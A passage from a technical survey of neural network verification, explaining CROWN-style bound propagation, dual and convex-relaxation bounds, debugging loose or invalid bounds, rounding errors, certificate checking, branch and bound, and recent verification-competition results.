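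According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), alpha-beta-CROWN could compute some intermediate bounds with mixed-integer programming, an exact method, and the rest with alpha-CROWN.

### The Lagrangian dual

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, start from the exact network instead of a relaxation. They remove each equation of the network from the constraints and add it to the objective, multiplied by a free number. For a margin to be minimized, the added terms are

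$$\mu^\top(v-W\phi-b)\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda^\top(\phi'-\sigma(v)),$$

where $\phi$ is the layer's input and $\phi'$ its output. Both terms are zero for the network's actual values. The minimum over all values in the given intervals therefore cannot exceed the true minimum margin, whatever the multipliers are.

Without the equations, the neurons no longer depend on one another, so the method can minimize each one's contribution separately. For an activation function, the problem is

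$$\min_{v\in[l,u]}\ \mu v-\lambda\,\sigma(v).$$

For ReLU, the minimum is at $l$, 0 or $u$. For a sigmoid, it is at an endpoint or where the curve's slope equals $\mu/\lambda$. The method can therefore handle general activation functions without bounding them with lines. It also works for any input set over which a linear function is easy to optimize, such as all images with at most $k$ altered pixels.

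This dual starts from the exact network, but Dvijotham and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that for ReLU it gives no better bound than the triangle linear program. This is because the expression $\mu v-\lambda r$ is linear in $(v,r)$, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing it. For the graph of a ReLU, that region is the triangle.

With $\lambda=-g$ and $\mu=-ag$, where $a$ is the slope of the lower line, the neuron's contribution is the minimum of $g(\mathrm{ReLU}(v)-av)$. For $g>0$ and $a$ between 0 and 1, this minimum is zero. A slope outside that range is still allowed, but the line has to move down. For $z_2\in[-10,18]$ with $g=2.75$ and $a=1.1$, this lowers the bound by 4.95. Kern and colleagues' shifting method, described earlier, solves the same one-dimensional problem to find the intercept of a line with a given slope.

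Finding the best bound over the multipliers is a convex optimization problem, so any local optimum is global. This is not guaranteed when optimizing over the slopes, as Dvijotham and colleagues point out about Wong and Kolter's version. The slopes of successive layers multiply each other, so the bound contains products such as $a_1a_2$. A gradient-based search over the slopes may therefore stop before it reaches the best bound, but the bound it finds is still sound.

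### One framework for both views

Salman and colleagues extend these results beyond ReLU. They replace the exact equation for the activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. The tightest such pair encloses the smallest convex region containing the function's graph. For tanh, part of this region's boundary is curved, so the problem is convex but no longer a linear program.

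Salman and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum if the slopes of the bounding functions are limited. Linear programs with an optimum always have this property, but other convex problems may not. The usual sufficient condition, Slater's condition, requires a point strictly inside the constraints. No such point exists if, for example, a neuron can only take the value at one end of its interval, so the proof of Theorem 4.1 does not rely on that condition.

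Theorem 4.2 shows that the Lagrangian dual of the exact network gives the same bound as the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation. The theorem requires each input of a nonlinear layer to affect only one output. Ordinary activation functions satisfy this condition, and so does max-pooling if its windows do not overlap.

CROWN, DeepPoly, and Wong and Kolter's method are fast approximations within this framework, so none of them can give a tighter bound than the optimum of the relaxation. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. In their experiments, even solving the relaxation exactly certified robustness only to perturbations much smaller than those found by attacks.

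*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* attributes the remaining looseness to the intervals. If the values before a ReLU layer could vary independently within their intervals, alpha-CROWN's best slopes would give the exact minimum over that layer.

### Optimizing the intermediate bounds as well

Alpha-CROWN, introduced in *Fast and Complete* (2020), needs no linear programming solver. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* reports that alpha-CROWN can give tighter bounds than a typical linear program when it also optimizes the intermediate bounds. This is consistent with the equality above, which holds when the intermediate bounds are fixed. Tighter intermediate bounds shrink the triangles and so raise the linear program's optimum.

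In the example, the upper bound on $y_1$ was 28 because the lower slope of $z_2$ was 0. With a slope of $a$, the bound is $28-12a$ for $a$ up to $7/24$, where it reaches its best value, 24.5. The smaller interval $[-36,24.5]$ lowers the upper line for $y_1$, and a final pass, using the slope that is best for that pass, gives a bound of $-36.75$.

| Interval for $y_1$ | Source of the interval | Output bound, best slopes | Output bound, linear program |
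|---|---|---|---|
| $[-36,\,28]$ | Backward pass with lower slopes 0 | $-40.69$ | $-40.69$ |
| $[-36,\,24.5]$ | Backward pass with best slopes | $-36.75$ | $-36.75$ |
| $[-36,\,22]$ | Exact range | $-33.65$ | $-33$ |

The best slope for a neuron depends on the bound. For the upper bound on $y_1$, the best slope for $z_2$ is $7/24$, or about 0.29, but for the output bound it is about 0.07. If both bounds had to use the same slope, the best output bound would be about $-39.69$. LeCates and Wu therefore designed Luna to optimize the slopes for intermediate bounds together with those for the output.

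A linear program can also use the improved intervals. *Beta-CROWN* compares linear programs that take their intermediate bounds from Wong and Kolter's method, from CROWN and from jointly optimized CROWN, and reports that the choice matters on some networks. Salman and colleagues instead solve linear programs for every hidden neuron, which gives the tightest intervals the triangle relaxation can give. Optimized slopes cannot produce tighter bounds than this, because the best slopes and linear programs also give the same bounds at each hidden neuron.

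With adaptive slopes, verification can fail for one ball and succeed for a larger one. This cannot happen if the optimization finds the best slopes for every neuron. A larger ball then gives intervals at least as wide, and the triangle over a wider interval contains the triangle over a narrower one. The bound therefore cannot rise as the radius grows, so bisection converges to the largest radius that the method can certify.

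## Finding out why a bound is loose or invalid

If a verifier's lower bound on the margin is negative, either the property is false or the bound is loose. A bound can also be invalid, meaning it lies above the true minimum, in which case the verifier may report a false property as proven.

### Locating the looseness

Suppose we want to prove that the example network's output stays above $-50$ on the square of radius 2. This is true, since the minimum is $-33$, but CROWN with adaptive slopes gives a lower bound of only $-78$. Five tests help to find the cause:

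1. Run an attack on the same input set. If it finds a violation, the property is false and no method can prove it. Otherwise, the lowest output it finds limits how far the bound could still rise. An output below the supposed lower bound shows that the bound is invalid.
2. Compute the IBP bounds. If they are tighter than CROWN's, the lower slopes are badly chosen for this network.
3. Optimize the slopes. A large improvement confirms that the slopes were the problem. If a large gap to the attack remains, it may come from relaxing each neuron separately, which calls for splitting or a stronger method.
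4. Count the unstable neurons in each layer, and compare their intervals with the values that occur at sampled inputs. The looseness starts at the first layer where the intervals are much wider than the sampled ranges.
5. Vary $\epsilon$. If the bound suddenly drops away from the attack's result at some radius, look at the neurons that become unstable there.

In the example, an attack finds an output of $-33$ at $(2,1.5)$, leaving a gap of 45 to explain. IBP gives $-56$, which suggests that the slopes are the cause. The first layer's intervals are exact. In the second layer, adaptive slopes give $y_1\in[-40,38.67]$ and $y_2\in[-8,24.29]$, while the true ranges are $[-36,22]$ and $[0,20]$. CROWN therefore treats $y_2$ as unstable, although IBP proves that it is always on.

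Making one change at a time shows how much each cause contributes:

| Change | Lower bound | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN with adaptive slopes | $-78$ | – |
| Use IBP's intervals where they are tighter | $-66$ | 12 |
| Set the lower slopes to 0 | $-42$ | 24 |
| Optimize the slopes for the output | $-40.69$ | 1.31 |
| Optimize them for the intermediate bounds too | $-36.75$ | 3.94 |
| Lowest output found by the attack | $-33$ | 3.75 |

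Setting the slopes to 0 is enough to prove the property. The gain credited to each change depends on the order in which the changes are made, so the individual figures are only a guide.

The next table varies the radius.

| Radius | Unstable neurons, layers 1 and 2 | IBP | CROWN, adaptive | CROWN, slopes 0 | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 and 1 | $-5.5$ | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 1 | $-17.5$ | $-7.5$ | $-7.5$ | $-6.5$ |
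| 1 | 2 and 2 | $-32$ | $-31$ | $-24$ | $-16.5$ |
| 2 | 2 and 2 | $-56$ | $-78$ | $-42$ | $-33$ |

At radius 0.5, CROWN's full output range is $[-7.5,9.5]$, much narrower than IBP's $[-17.5,12.5]$. IBP overtakes the adaptive slopes between radius 1 and 1.1.

Setting the radius to zero is another useful test. Both bounds should then equal the network's ordinary output (6 in the example), apart from rounding error. A larger difference points to a programming error or a mismatch between the network and the verifier's copy of it.

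### When CROWN is looser than IBP

In the example, CROWN is looser than IBP because an adaptive slope of 1 lets the lower line fall below zero, as seen earlier in this network's backward pass. IBP's lower bound on a ReLU's output is never negative.

Researchers first noticed the effect on networks trained with IBP. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu and colleagues measured it on a large convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with IBP at radius $8.8/255$ and tested at $8/255$. "Verified error" is 100% minus verified accuracy.

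| Method | Verified error, adaptive slopes | Verified error, lower slopes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP (uses no slopes) | 70.10% | 70.10% |
| IBP+backward | 85.66% | 70.01% |
| Forward mode | 100% | 70.05% |
| Forward+backward | 99.99% | 69.98% |

With adaptive slopes, the average lower bound on the margins was 2.1 for IBP, $-12$ for IBP+backward and about $-246{,}000$ for forward mode. The comparison leaves out fully backward CROWN because it needed more than the graphics card's 12 GB of memory and took about half an hour per image on a CPU.

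Their explanation starts from the fact that IBP is a special case of CROWN. If every neuron is bounded by the constant lines $\sigma(l)$ and $\sigma(u)$, the backward pass gives exactly the IBP bounds. For an unstable ReLU, these lines are 0 and $u$. CROWN's upper line never rises above $u$ on the interval $[l, u]$, so only its lower line can be worse than IBP's.

When the lower lines have slope 0, CROWN is never looser than IBP, and IBP+backward, forward mode and forward+backward fall between the two in tightness (Theorem 2 of Lyu and colleagues). The proof uses the fact that moving the lines closer to the activation function never loosens the final bound. This holds because, at each input, the backward pass finds the lowest output that the lines permit, and closer lines permit fewer values.

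On a normally trained MNIST classifier, Lyu and colleagues usually got tighter bounds from the adaptive slopes than from a slope of 0. More than 95% of the neurons in a normally trained network were unstable, whereas most neurons in the IBP-trained one were always off. Both methods use the line 0 for a neuron that is always off, which explains why even the better slopes improved on IBP by only about 0.1 percentage points.

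So many inactive neurons may also limit what a network can learn. Lyu and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that becomes flat again above a learned threshold, so a neuron with a positive output can also be insensitive to small changes. For IBP training on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of $2/255$, their best version reduced the verified error from 55.2% to 47.8% and the error on unaltered images from 39.2% to 34.2%.

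With any slopes, the program can also keep the intersection of the IBP and backward intervals for every neuron, as in the algorithm by Tang described earlier. In the example, this raised the bound from $-78$ to $-66$. If the program also keeps the tighter of the two bounds at the output, the result can't be worse than IBP's.

### How the error depends on the weights

Tang also derives a limit on the error for parallel lines, the kind used in Fast-Lin. Let $g_i$ be the coefficient that the backward pass has accumulated for the output of neuron $i$. The computed lower bound is below the true minimum by at most

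$$\sum_i |g_i|\,\frac{u_i|l_i|}{u_i-l_i},$$

where the sum runs over the unstable neurons. The fraction is the vertical distance between a neuron's two lines, so a wide interval does little harm if the neuron hardly affects the output.

With parallel lines, the example network at radius 2 has a lower bound of $-60.6$, which is 27.6 below the true minimum. The formula limits the error to 61.1, of which $y_1$ contributes 34.6, $z_2$ 17.0, $z_1$ 5.6 and $y_2$ 3.8. This limit is more than twice the actual error, but its terms suggest which intervals to tighten first.

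How depth affects the error depends on the size of the weights. Tang considers networks with layers of width $d$, no biases, and all weights equal to $1/d^p$. Only the first layer can then have unstable neurons, because all later values are nonnegative. Each later layer adds up $d$ equal errors and multiplies the sum by $1/d^p$, so the error changes by a factor of $d^{1-p}$. For $d=100$, it shrinks to a tenth at every layer if $p=1.5$ and grows tenfold if $p=0.5$. Tang calls this a phase transition. But the network's outputs change by the same factor, so the error does not grow relative to them.

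The paper's last result is that carrying the backward pass all the way to the input can give an arbitrarily worse bound than stopping at an earlier layer and using that layer's numerical intervals. The proof assumes parallel lines and IBP intervals, but the same effect occurs in the example with adaptive slopes. If the final pass stops at the outputs of the first hidden layer, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)\in[0,7]$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\in[0,18]$, the lower bound is $-52.8$ instead of $-78$. Stopping there is equivalent to using IBP's constant lines for that layer, so it would never help if the lower slopes were 0.

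### Bounds that are wrong

A program that saves intermediate bounds can easily produce an invalid result, because reusing them is safe only if the new input set lies inside the old one. Suppose it computes them for radius 0.3, where $y_1\in[-9.4,1.4]$, and reuses them for radius 0.4. The final pass gives a lower bound of 0.73, so the program certifies the larger ball, but the input $(0.4,0.6)$ in that ball has output $-2.4$.

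To find such an error, we can evaluate the network at many inputs in the set and compare every hidden value with its interval. At $(0.4,0.6)$, $y_1$ is 3.2, outside its supposed range. We can start looking for the error at the first layer with a violation. If we find none, the bounds may still be wrong somewhere else.

The bounding rule for an operation can also contain a mistake. If a programmer writes $u$ instead of $l$ in the upper line of a ReLU, the line becomes $\frac{u}{u-l}(y-u)$, which lies below the ReLU at every point of the interval. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language for writing such rules so that a program can check them for all possible inputs. In tests with randomly inserted errors, such as a minus for a plus, a minimum for a maximum or an upper bound for a lower one, the checker detected the unsoundness for every operation tested, usually in less than a second for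 basic operations. The checker requires statements that an automatic solver can decide, and according to *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), some rules that the language can express do not meet this requirement.

A verifier based on correct rules can still give wrong results because of faults in its software. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set of tests on vision Transformers. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the result turned out to be wrong because of a problem with an external solver. To help catch such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a collection of 26 test networks with 206 hidden but known counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify chosen inputs by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else, then discarded the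 cases in which a stronger attack found a counterexample. The collection exposed bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and a third verifier, NeuralSAT.

These networks also show that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version in which every property is false, so a "verified" result probably means the tool has a bug.

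A bound can also be correct for the network the verifier read but not for the original model. Verifiers often read an exported copy of a model, and *TorchLean* lists ways the copy can differ from the original. An export tool that records one run of the program may miss branches that run did not take. The two versions may also treat the edges of an image differently, or one may still be in training mode. Preprocessing can change the meaning of $\epsilon$. If the deployed system divides pixel values by 0.25 before they reach the network, a certificate for changes of 0.01 in the network's input covers changes of only 0.0025 in the picture. Comparing the outputs of both versions on the same raw inputs reveals many of these differences.

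### Rounding errors

CROWN's soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, calculating from left to right gives 0 for $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ but 1 for $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such differences can invalidate a proof. They darkened images until a complete verifier, MIPVerify, could barely prove the prediction robust, then searched for an input in the ball that rounding pushed across the decision boundary. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five convolution implementations and found an adversarial example in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm that had the largest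 rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the 82.

CROWN's looseness gave it some protection. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bound fell below zero while the true margin was still well above zero. This protection can fail, as Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN certified a false property. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images, so the risk is not limited to borderline images.

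People often guard against rounding errors by verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary or requiring a small positive margin. Jia and Rinard point out that neither precaution guarantees a valid result, because a network can amplify rounding errors by any factor. A verifier can instead account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

Covering the deployed network's rounding errors is harder. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish bounding the exact mathematical function from bounding what a particular computer calculates. None of the verifiers they tested, including DeepPoly and descendants of CROWN, reliably bounded what the computer calculates. Bound propagation can do so if the deployed network always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the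 same precision and rounding rules, but graphics processors often change the order from run to run. For an ordinary network and a comfortable margin, the difference between the exact and computed outputs is usually tiny, but it matters when someone else supplied the network and may have designed it to mislead the verifier.

### Checking a certificate independently

If a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on it. To make a proof equally easy to check, the verifier has to output more than "verified". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifiers are too complex to prove correct, so they should produce certificates for a small, separate checker.

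CROWN's calculation is well suited to certificate checking. A certificate can contain the intermediate bounds, the lines and the coefficients, and the checker confirms that each line bounds its activation function and that each substitution is correct. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the lower slopes, because every slope between 0 and 1 is valid.

Marabou already produces certificates of a different kind. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the checker mainly walks through a tree of cases and adds up linear equations, and the check fails if rounding made the verifier's result wrong. The original checker was itself an ordinary C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with one written in Imandra, a language and proof system that can prove the checker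 correct.

*TorchLean* checks CROWN bounds by recalculating each step in a Lean library. Another program may supply the bounds and optimized slopes. In a test on 30 properties of MNIST networks, the checked CROWN calculation proved 6, while an unchecked alpha-CROWN program reported 13 as verified. The recalculation used ordinary floating-point numbers, whose behaviour can't be analysed in Lean's proof system, so the results still depend on an unproved assumption about rounding.

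All these checkers need the network's weights, which a company may want to keep secret. *Certified but Private* presents PANDA, which turns a CROWN calculation into a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. The owner first publishes a commitment to the weights and all the numbers in the calculation, which hides them but prevents the owner from changing them later. The owner then proves that the hidden numbers satisfy the equations of the backward pass.

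The lines around the activations need a separate argument, because no one can test every point of an interval. For an unstable ReLU, it is enough to show that the upper line meets the function at both ends and that the lower line has slope 0 or 1 and passes through the origin. For an S-shaped function, the gap between the curve and a line is smallest at an endpoint or where their slopes are equal, which happens at no more than two points. Checking four points is therefore enough. For the upper line of tanh on $[-1,2]$ used earlier, they are:

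| Point | Height of the line | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | $-0.76$ | $-0.76$ |
| $-0.458$ | $-0.32$ | $-0.43$ |
| $0.458$ | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.96 |

A point where the slopes are equal may lie outside the interval, where the line doesn't have to be valid. Revealing whether the point is outside would leak information about the weights, so PANDA combines the possible cases into inequalities that it can check without revealing which case applies.

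On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer and about 2.9 million parameters, CROWN takes 0.44 seconds. With ReLU, generating the proof takes 226 seconds and checking it takes 10. With tanh, the times are 334 and 14 seconds. The only earlier system that could prove robustness in this way handled networks of about 100 parameters.

PANDA proves the bound for a version of the network whose values are rounded to integers. In the experiments, it confirmed every property that CROWN had certified, but there is no proof that the floating-point network is also robust. The published program also uses simpler variants of the cryptographic protocols that do not yet hide the weights. *Certified but Private* reports that Azkaban, a system developed at the same time, uses interval arithmetic to keep the guarantee valid despite the conversion to integers, but that its proofs are larger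 and take longer to generate. A customer would also need evidence that the company's service runs the network it has committed to.

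## Choosing between CROWN and other incomplete verifiers

Plain CROWN, which uses adaptive slopes without optimizing them, is one of the faster incomplete verifiers. The table lists it with its main alternatives, ordered roughly by how much computation each needs.

| Method | What it adds | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | Numerical bounds only | About two ordinary passes |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | Linear functions of the input, plus a new variable for each unstable neuron so that errors can cancel | One forward pass that carries all these variables |
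| Plain CROWN | Different slopes for the lines above and below a neuron | One backward row per neuron |
| Alpha-CROWN | Lower slopes chosen to tighten the final bound | A CROWN calculation and its gradient at every optimization step |
| Triangle linear program | All three sides of the triangle around each unstable ReLU | Two linear programs per neuron |
| Multi-neuron relaxations | Inequalities that link several neurons in a layer | Larger linear programs, plus the search for useful inequalities |
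| Semidefinite programs | Products of neuron values as extra unknowns, which capture interactions within a layer | One very large optimization problem |

According to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, semidefinite programs are still too slow for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation handles millions.

More computation does not guarantee a tighter bound. For the example network at radius 2, the true minimum is $-33$. IBP gives a lower bound of $-56$, which is tighter than the $-60.6$ from DeepZ and the $-78$ from plain CROWN, although both take more computation. Alpha-CROWN and the triangle linear program both give $-36.75$.

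Some verifiers are provably at least as tight as others. With the same intermediate bounds, the triangle linear program is never looser than IBP, DeepZ, CROWN or alpha-CROWN, though alpha-CROWN with the best slopes usually matches its bound, as explained earlier. Adding valid inequalities to the triangle program cannot loosen its bound, so relaxations that add constraints over several neurons are at least as tight as the triangle program.

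Other orderings are common but not guaranteed. CROWN usually gives tighter bounds than DeepZ and IBP on normally trained networks, but the example shows that its bounds can be looser than both. Neither semidefinite programs nor the triangle linear program is always tighter. Salman and colleagues point out that the linear program can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron, and that the semidefinite program is tighter in other cases.

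### The convex relaxation barrier

No method that relaxes each ReLU separately over its interval can give a tighter bound than the optimum of the triangle linear program. This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier. Salman and colleagues measured how much a verifier would gain by reaching it. They solved the linear programs exactly, first for every hidden neuron and then for every margin, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

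They compared the results with Wong and Kolter's fast backward pass, with an attack, and with an exact solver limited to an hour per problem. The table gives results for an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Each percentage is a bound on the share of test images that the network misclassifies after the worst permitted change.

| Training and radius | Attack (lower bound) | Exact solver (range) | Best linear program (upper bound) | Wong and Kolter (upper bound) |
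|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound, 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For networks trained in the first two ways, the exact linear programs closed between 3% and 36% of the gap between Wong and Kolter's bound and the attack. In the second row, the exact solver proved enough additional images robust to lower the upper bound by another 27 percentage points, so most of the remaining gap there comes from the relaxation rather than from a weak attack. On the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, the fast method was already close to the exact answer.

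A second experiment compared the radius found by an attack with the certified radius on ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one, even when the exact linear programs were used for certification. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2.

The barrier applies to Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly, alpha-CROWN and the dual methods, but not to methods that relax several neurons together, use a neuron's individual inputs, or split the problem into cases.

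### Using several inputs or several neurons

The triangle relaxation treats a ReLU's input as a single number between $l$ and $u$, although that number is a weighted sum of several values, each with its own range. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) derives the smallest convex region for the ReLU and its weighted sum together, when each input to the sum lies in an interval.

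For $z_1=2x_1+x_2$ in the example at radius 2, the upper side of the triangle is $\tfrac{7}{12}(2x_1+x_2+5)$. The new relaxation has two upper planes instead:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)\le1.75x_1+3.5,\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)\le0.75x_1+x_2+2.5.$$

The old bound is a weighted average of the two new planes, so at every input at least one of them is as low or lower. At $(2,1.5)$, where the network reaches its minimum, the old bound is 6.125 and the second plane gives 5.5, the true value. With both planes in the linear program, the upper bound on $y_1$ falls from 24.5 to its exact value of 22. The lower bound on the output then rises from $-36.75$ to $-33$, the true minimum.

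The number of planes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. However, an algorithm can find the plane that any given point violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a verifier needs to add only a few planes.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this idea. OptC2V adds violated planes to the triangle linear program in three rounds. FastC2V, which needs no linear programming solver, first runs a backward pass with CROWN's lines and finds the input where the linear bound is worst. It then calculates the relaxed network's values at that input, replaces the upper lines that violate a new plane, and runs the backward pass again.

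The table shows how many of the first 1,000 MNIST test images each verifier certified, excluding those the network misclassified. One network has 6 layers of 100 neurons each, and the other has 9 layers of 200.

| Method | 6×100, radius 0.026 | Time per image | 9×200, radius 0.015 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly (same lines as CROWN) | 160 | 0.7 s | 259 | 5.6 s |
| FastC2V | 279 | 8.7 s | 392 | 57 s |
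| Triangle linear program | 201 | 51 s | 307 | 2,825 s |
| OptC2V | 429 | 137 s | 528 | 3,451 s |
| kPoly | 441 | not given | 506 | not given |
| Images that resisted an attack | 842 | – | 911 | – |

FastC2V applies a fast algorithm to a relaxation tighter than the triangle relaxation. On six of the seven networks tested, it certified more images than a linear program that solves the triangle relaxation exactly, and it took much less time.

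KPoly, from the group behind DeepPoly, relaxes several neurons of a layer jointly, which can give tighter bounds. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-x$ is always zero for $x\in[-1,1]$, but relaxing each ReLU with its own triangle allows $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=0.5$ at $x=0$, which gives a lower bound of $-0.5$. A joint relaxation can include the equation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$, which gives the exact answer. A verifier can combine joint constraints with planes over several inputs, because the two capture different dependencies.

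### CROWN inside branch and bound

Branch and bound divides a problem that CROWN cannot decide into smaller ones. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem, and repeats these steps:

1. It takes a subproblem from the list and computes a lower bound on the margin with CROWN or alpha-CROWN.
2. If the bound is positive, the property holds in that subproblem, which needs no more work.
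3. Otherwise, the verifier evaluates the network at a promising input. If the margin there is zero or negative, the property is false and the search ends.
4. If the input is not a counterexample, the verifier chooses an unstable neuron and adds two subproblems to the list, one with the neuron on and one with it off.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds for every input.

Suppose we want to prove that the example network's output stays above $-35$ at radius 2. Alpha-CROWN's bound of $-36.75$ is too loose to prove this, so we split on the sign of $z_1$. If $z_1\le0$, then $y_1$ cannot be positive, and the output equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, which is at least 0. If $z_1\ge0$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)=z_1$ needs no relaxation, and the best slopes give $y_1\le22$ and a lower bound of $-33$ on the output. Both lower bounds are above $-35$, so one split completes the proof.

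A split also restricts the inputs, but the plain backward pass doesn't use this restriction. Suppose we split $z_2$ instead and keep the interval $[-36,28]$ for $y_1$. If $z_2$ is off, the linear lower bound is the same as in the earlier backward pass, $-1.75x_1-0.875x_2-35.875$, with its minimum of $-42$ at $(2,3)$. But $z_2=6$ at that input, so the input is outside the case where $z_2$ is off. Beta-CROWN adds a term $\beta z_2$ with $\beta\ge0$. Since $z_2\le0$ in this case, the term is never positive and the bound remains valid. With $\beta=7/32$, the coefficient of $x_2$ becomes zero and the minimum rises to $-40.69$. For a neuron that is on, beta-CROWN subtracts the term instead. Each split neuron has its own $\beta$, and beta-CROWN optimizes all of them together with the lower slopes.

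CROWN is well suited to branch and bound because it can bound thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU, whereas linear programming solvers usually run on a CPU. The number of subproblems can still double with every neuron that needs splitting, so it matters which neurons are split.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, choose which neuron to split by looking at the input where CROWN's linear bound is lowest. They compare two neurons with equal influence on the output and intervals $[-2,18]$ and $[-4,4]$. If the neurons' values at that input are 8 and 0, their upper lines are too high by 1 and 2, so the second neuron is the better one to split even though its interval is narrower. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this rule led to smaller searches than established rules.

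When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input set instead of the neurons. For images with thousands of pixels, this usually creates too many pieces to check.

### Results from the 2026 competition

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, alpha-beta-CROWN won both tracks. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It also gave one incorrect answer. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, decided 3,108 problems. Like alpha-beta-CROWN, it combines optimized slopes with splitting on a GPU.

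The competition included a simple baseline, SuperSimple, which runs an attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples but proved only 544 properties. The table compares how many properties the two tools proved on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | SuperSimple | Alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 21 | 25 |
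| Sheared handwritten digits | 53 | 64 |
| Sentence classifiers | 161 | 418 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
| Image classifiers with certified training | 0 | 27 |

SuperSimple ran on a CPU and alpha-beta-CROWN on a GPU, so part of the difference may come from speed. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the last benchmark, also chose its problems partly for their difficulty. The CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and vision Transformer benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN or a similar method can certify, so their results are weak evidence of how often CROWN is enough.

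In 2017, a single Reluplex query on the collision-avoidance networks could take hours. Alpha-beta-CROWN decided all 186 problems, many of them in about two seconds.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision Transformer problems, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT's result needs caution because the benchmark excludes most images with known adversarial examples. A wrong proof could therefore easily go unnoticed, as happened with Marabou on similar networks in 2023.

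### Perturbations measured by Euclidean distance

Bound propagation is less effective for $\ell_2$ balls because it encloses the values before each activation layer in a box. The corners of the smallest box around an $n$-dimensional ball are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For $n=784$, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the factor is 28.

SDP-CROWN (2025) intersects the box with an axis-aligned ellipsoid and uses a semidefinite relaxation to derive linear bounds that hold on this smaller set. But a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid that encloses the tilted one can be much larger. The method therefore works best on networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant.

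*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (November 2026) keeps the tilted set in the form $\{Wx+b\}$, where $x$ ranges over the previous ellipsoid. An exact treatment would require a large matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, which takes a lot of computation to enforce. The paper instead uses a stricter condition that compares each diagonal entry with the sizes of the other entries in its row. This takes less computation and guarantees the original condition, so the bound remains sound. The method also optimizes the slopes freely instead of taking them from alpha-CROWN's family.

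The table gives verified accuracy against $\ell_2$ perturbations for four networks without Lipschitz regularization. The last column is an upper limit from an attack.

| Network and radius | Alpha-CROWN | Beta-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with splitting | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 3% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
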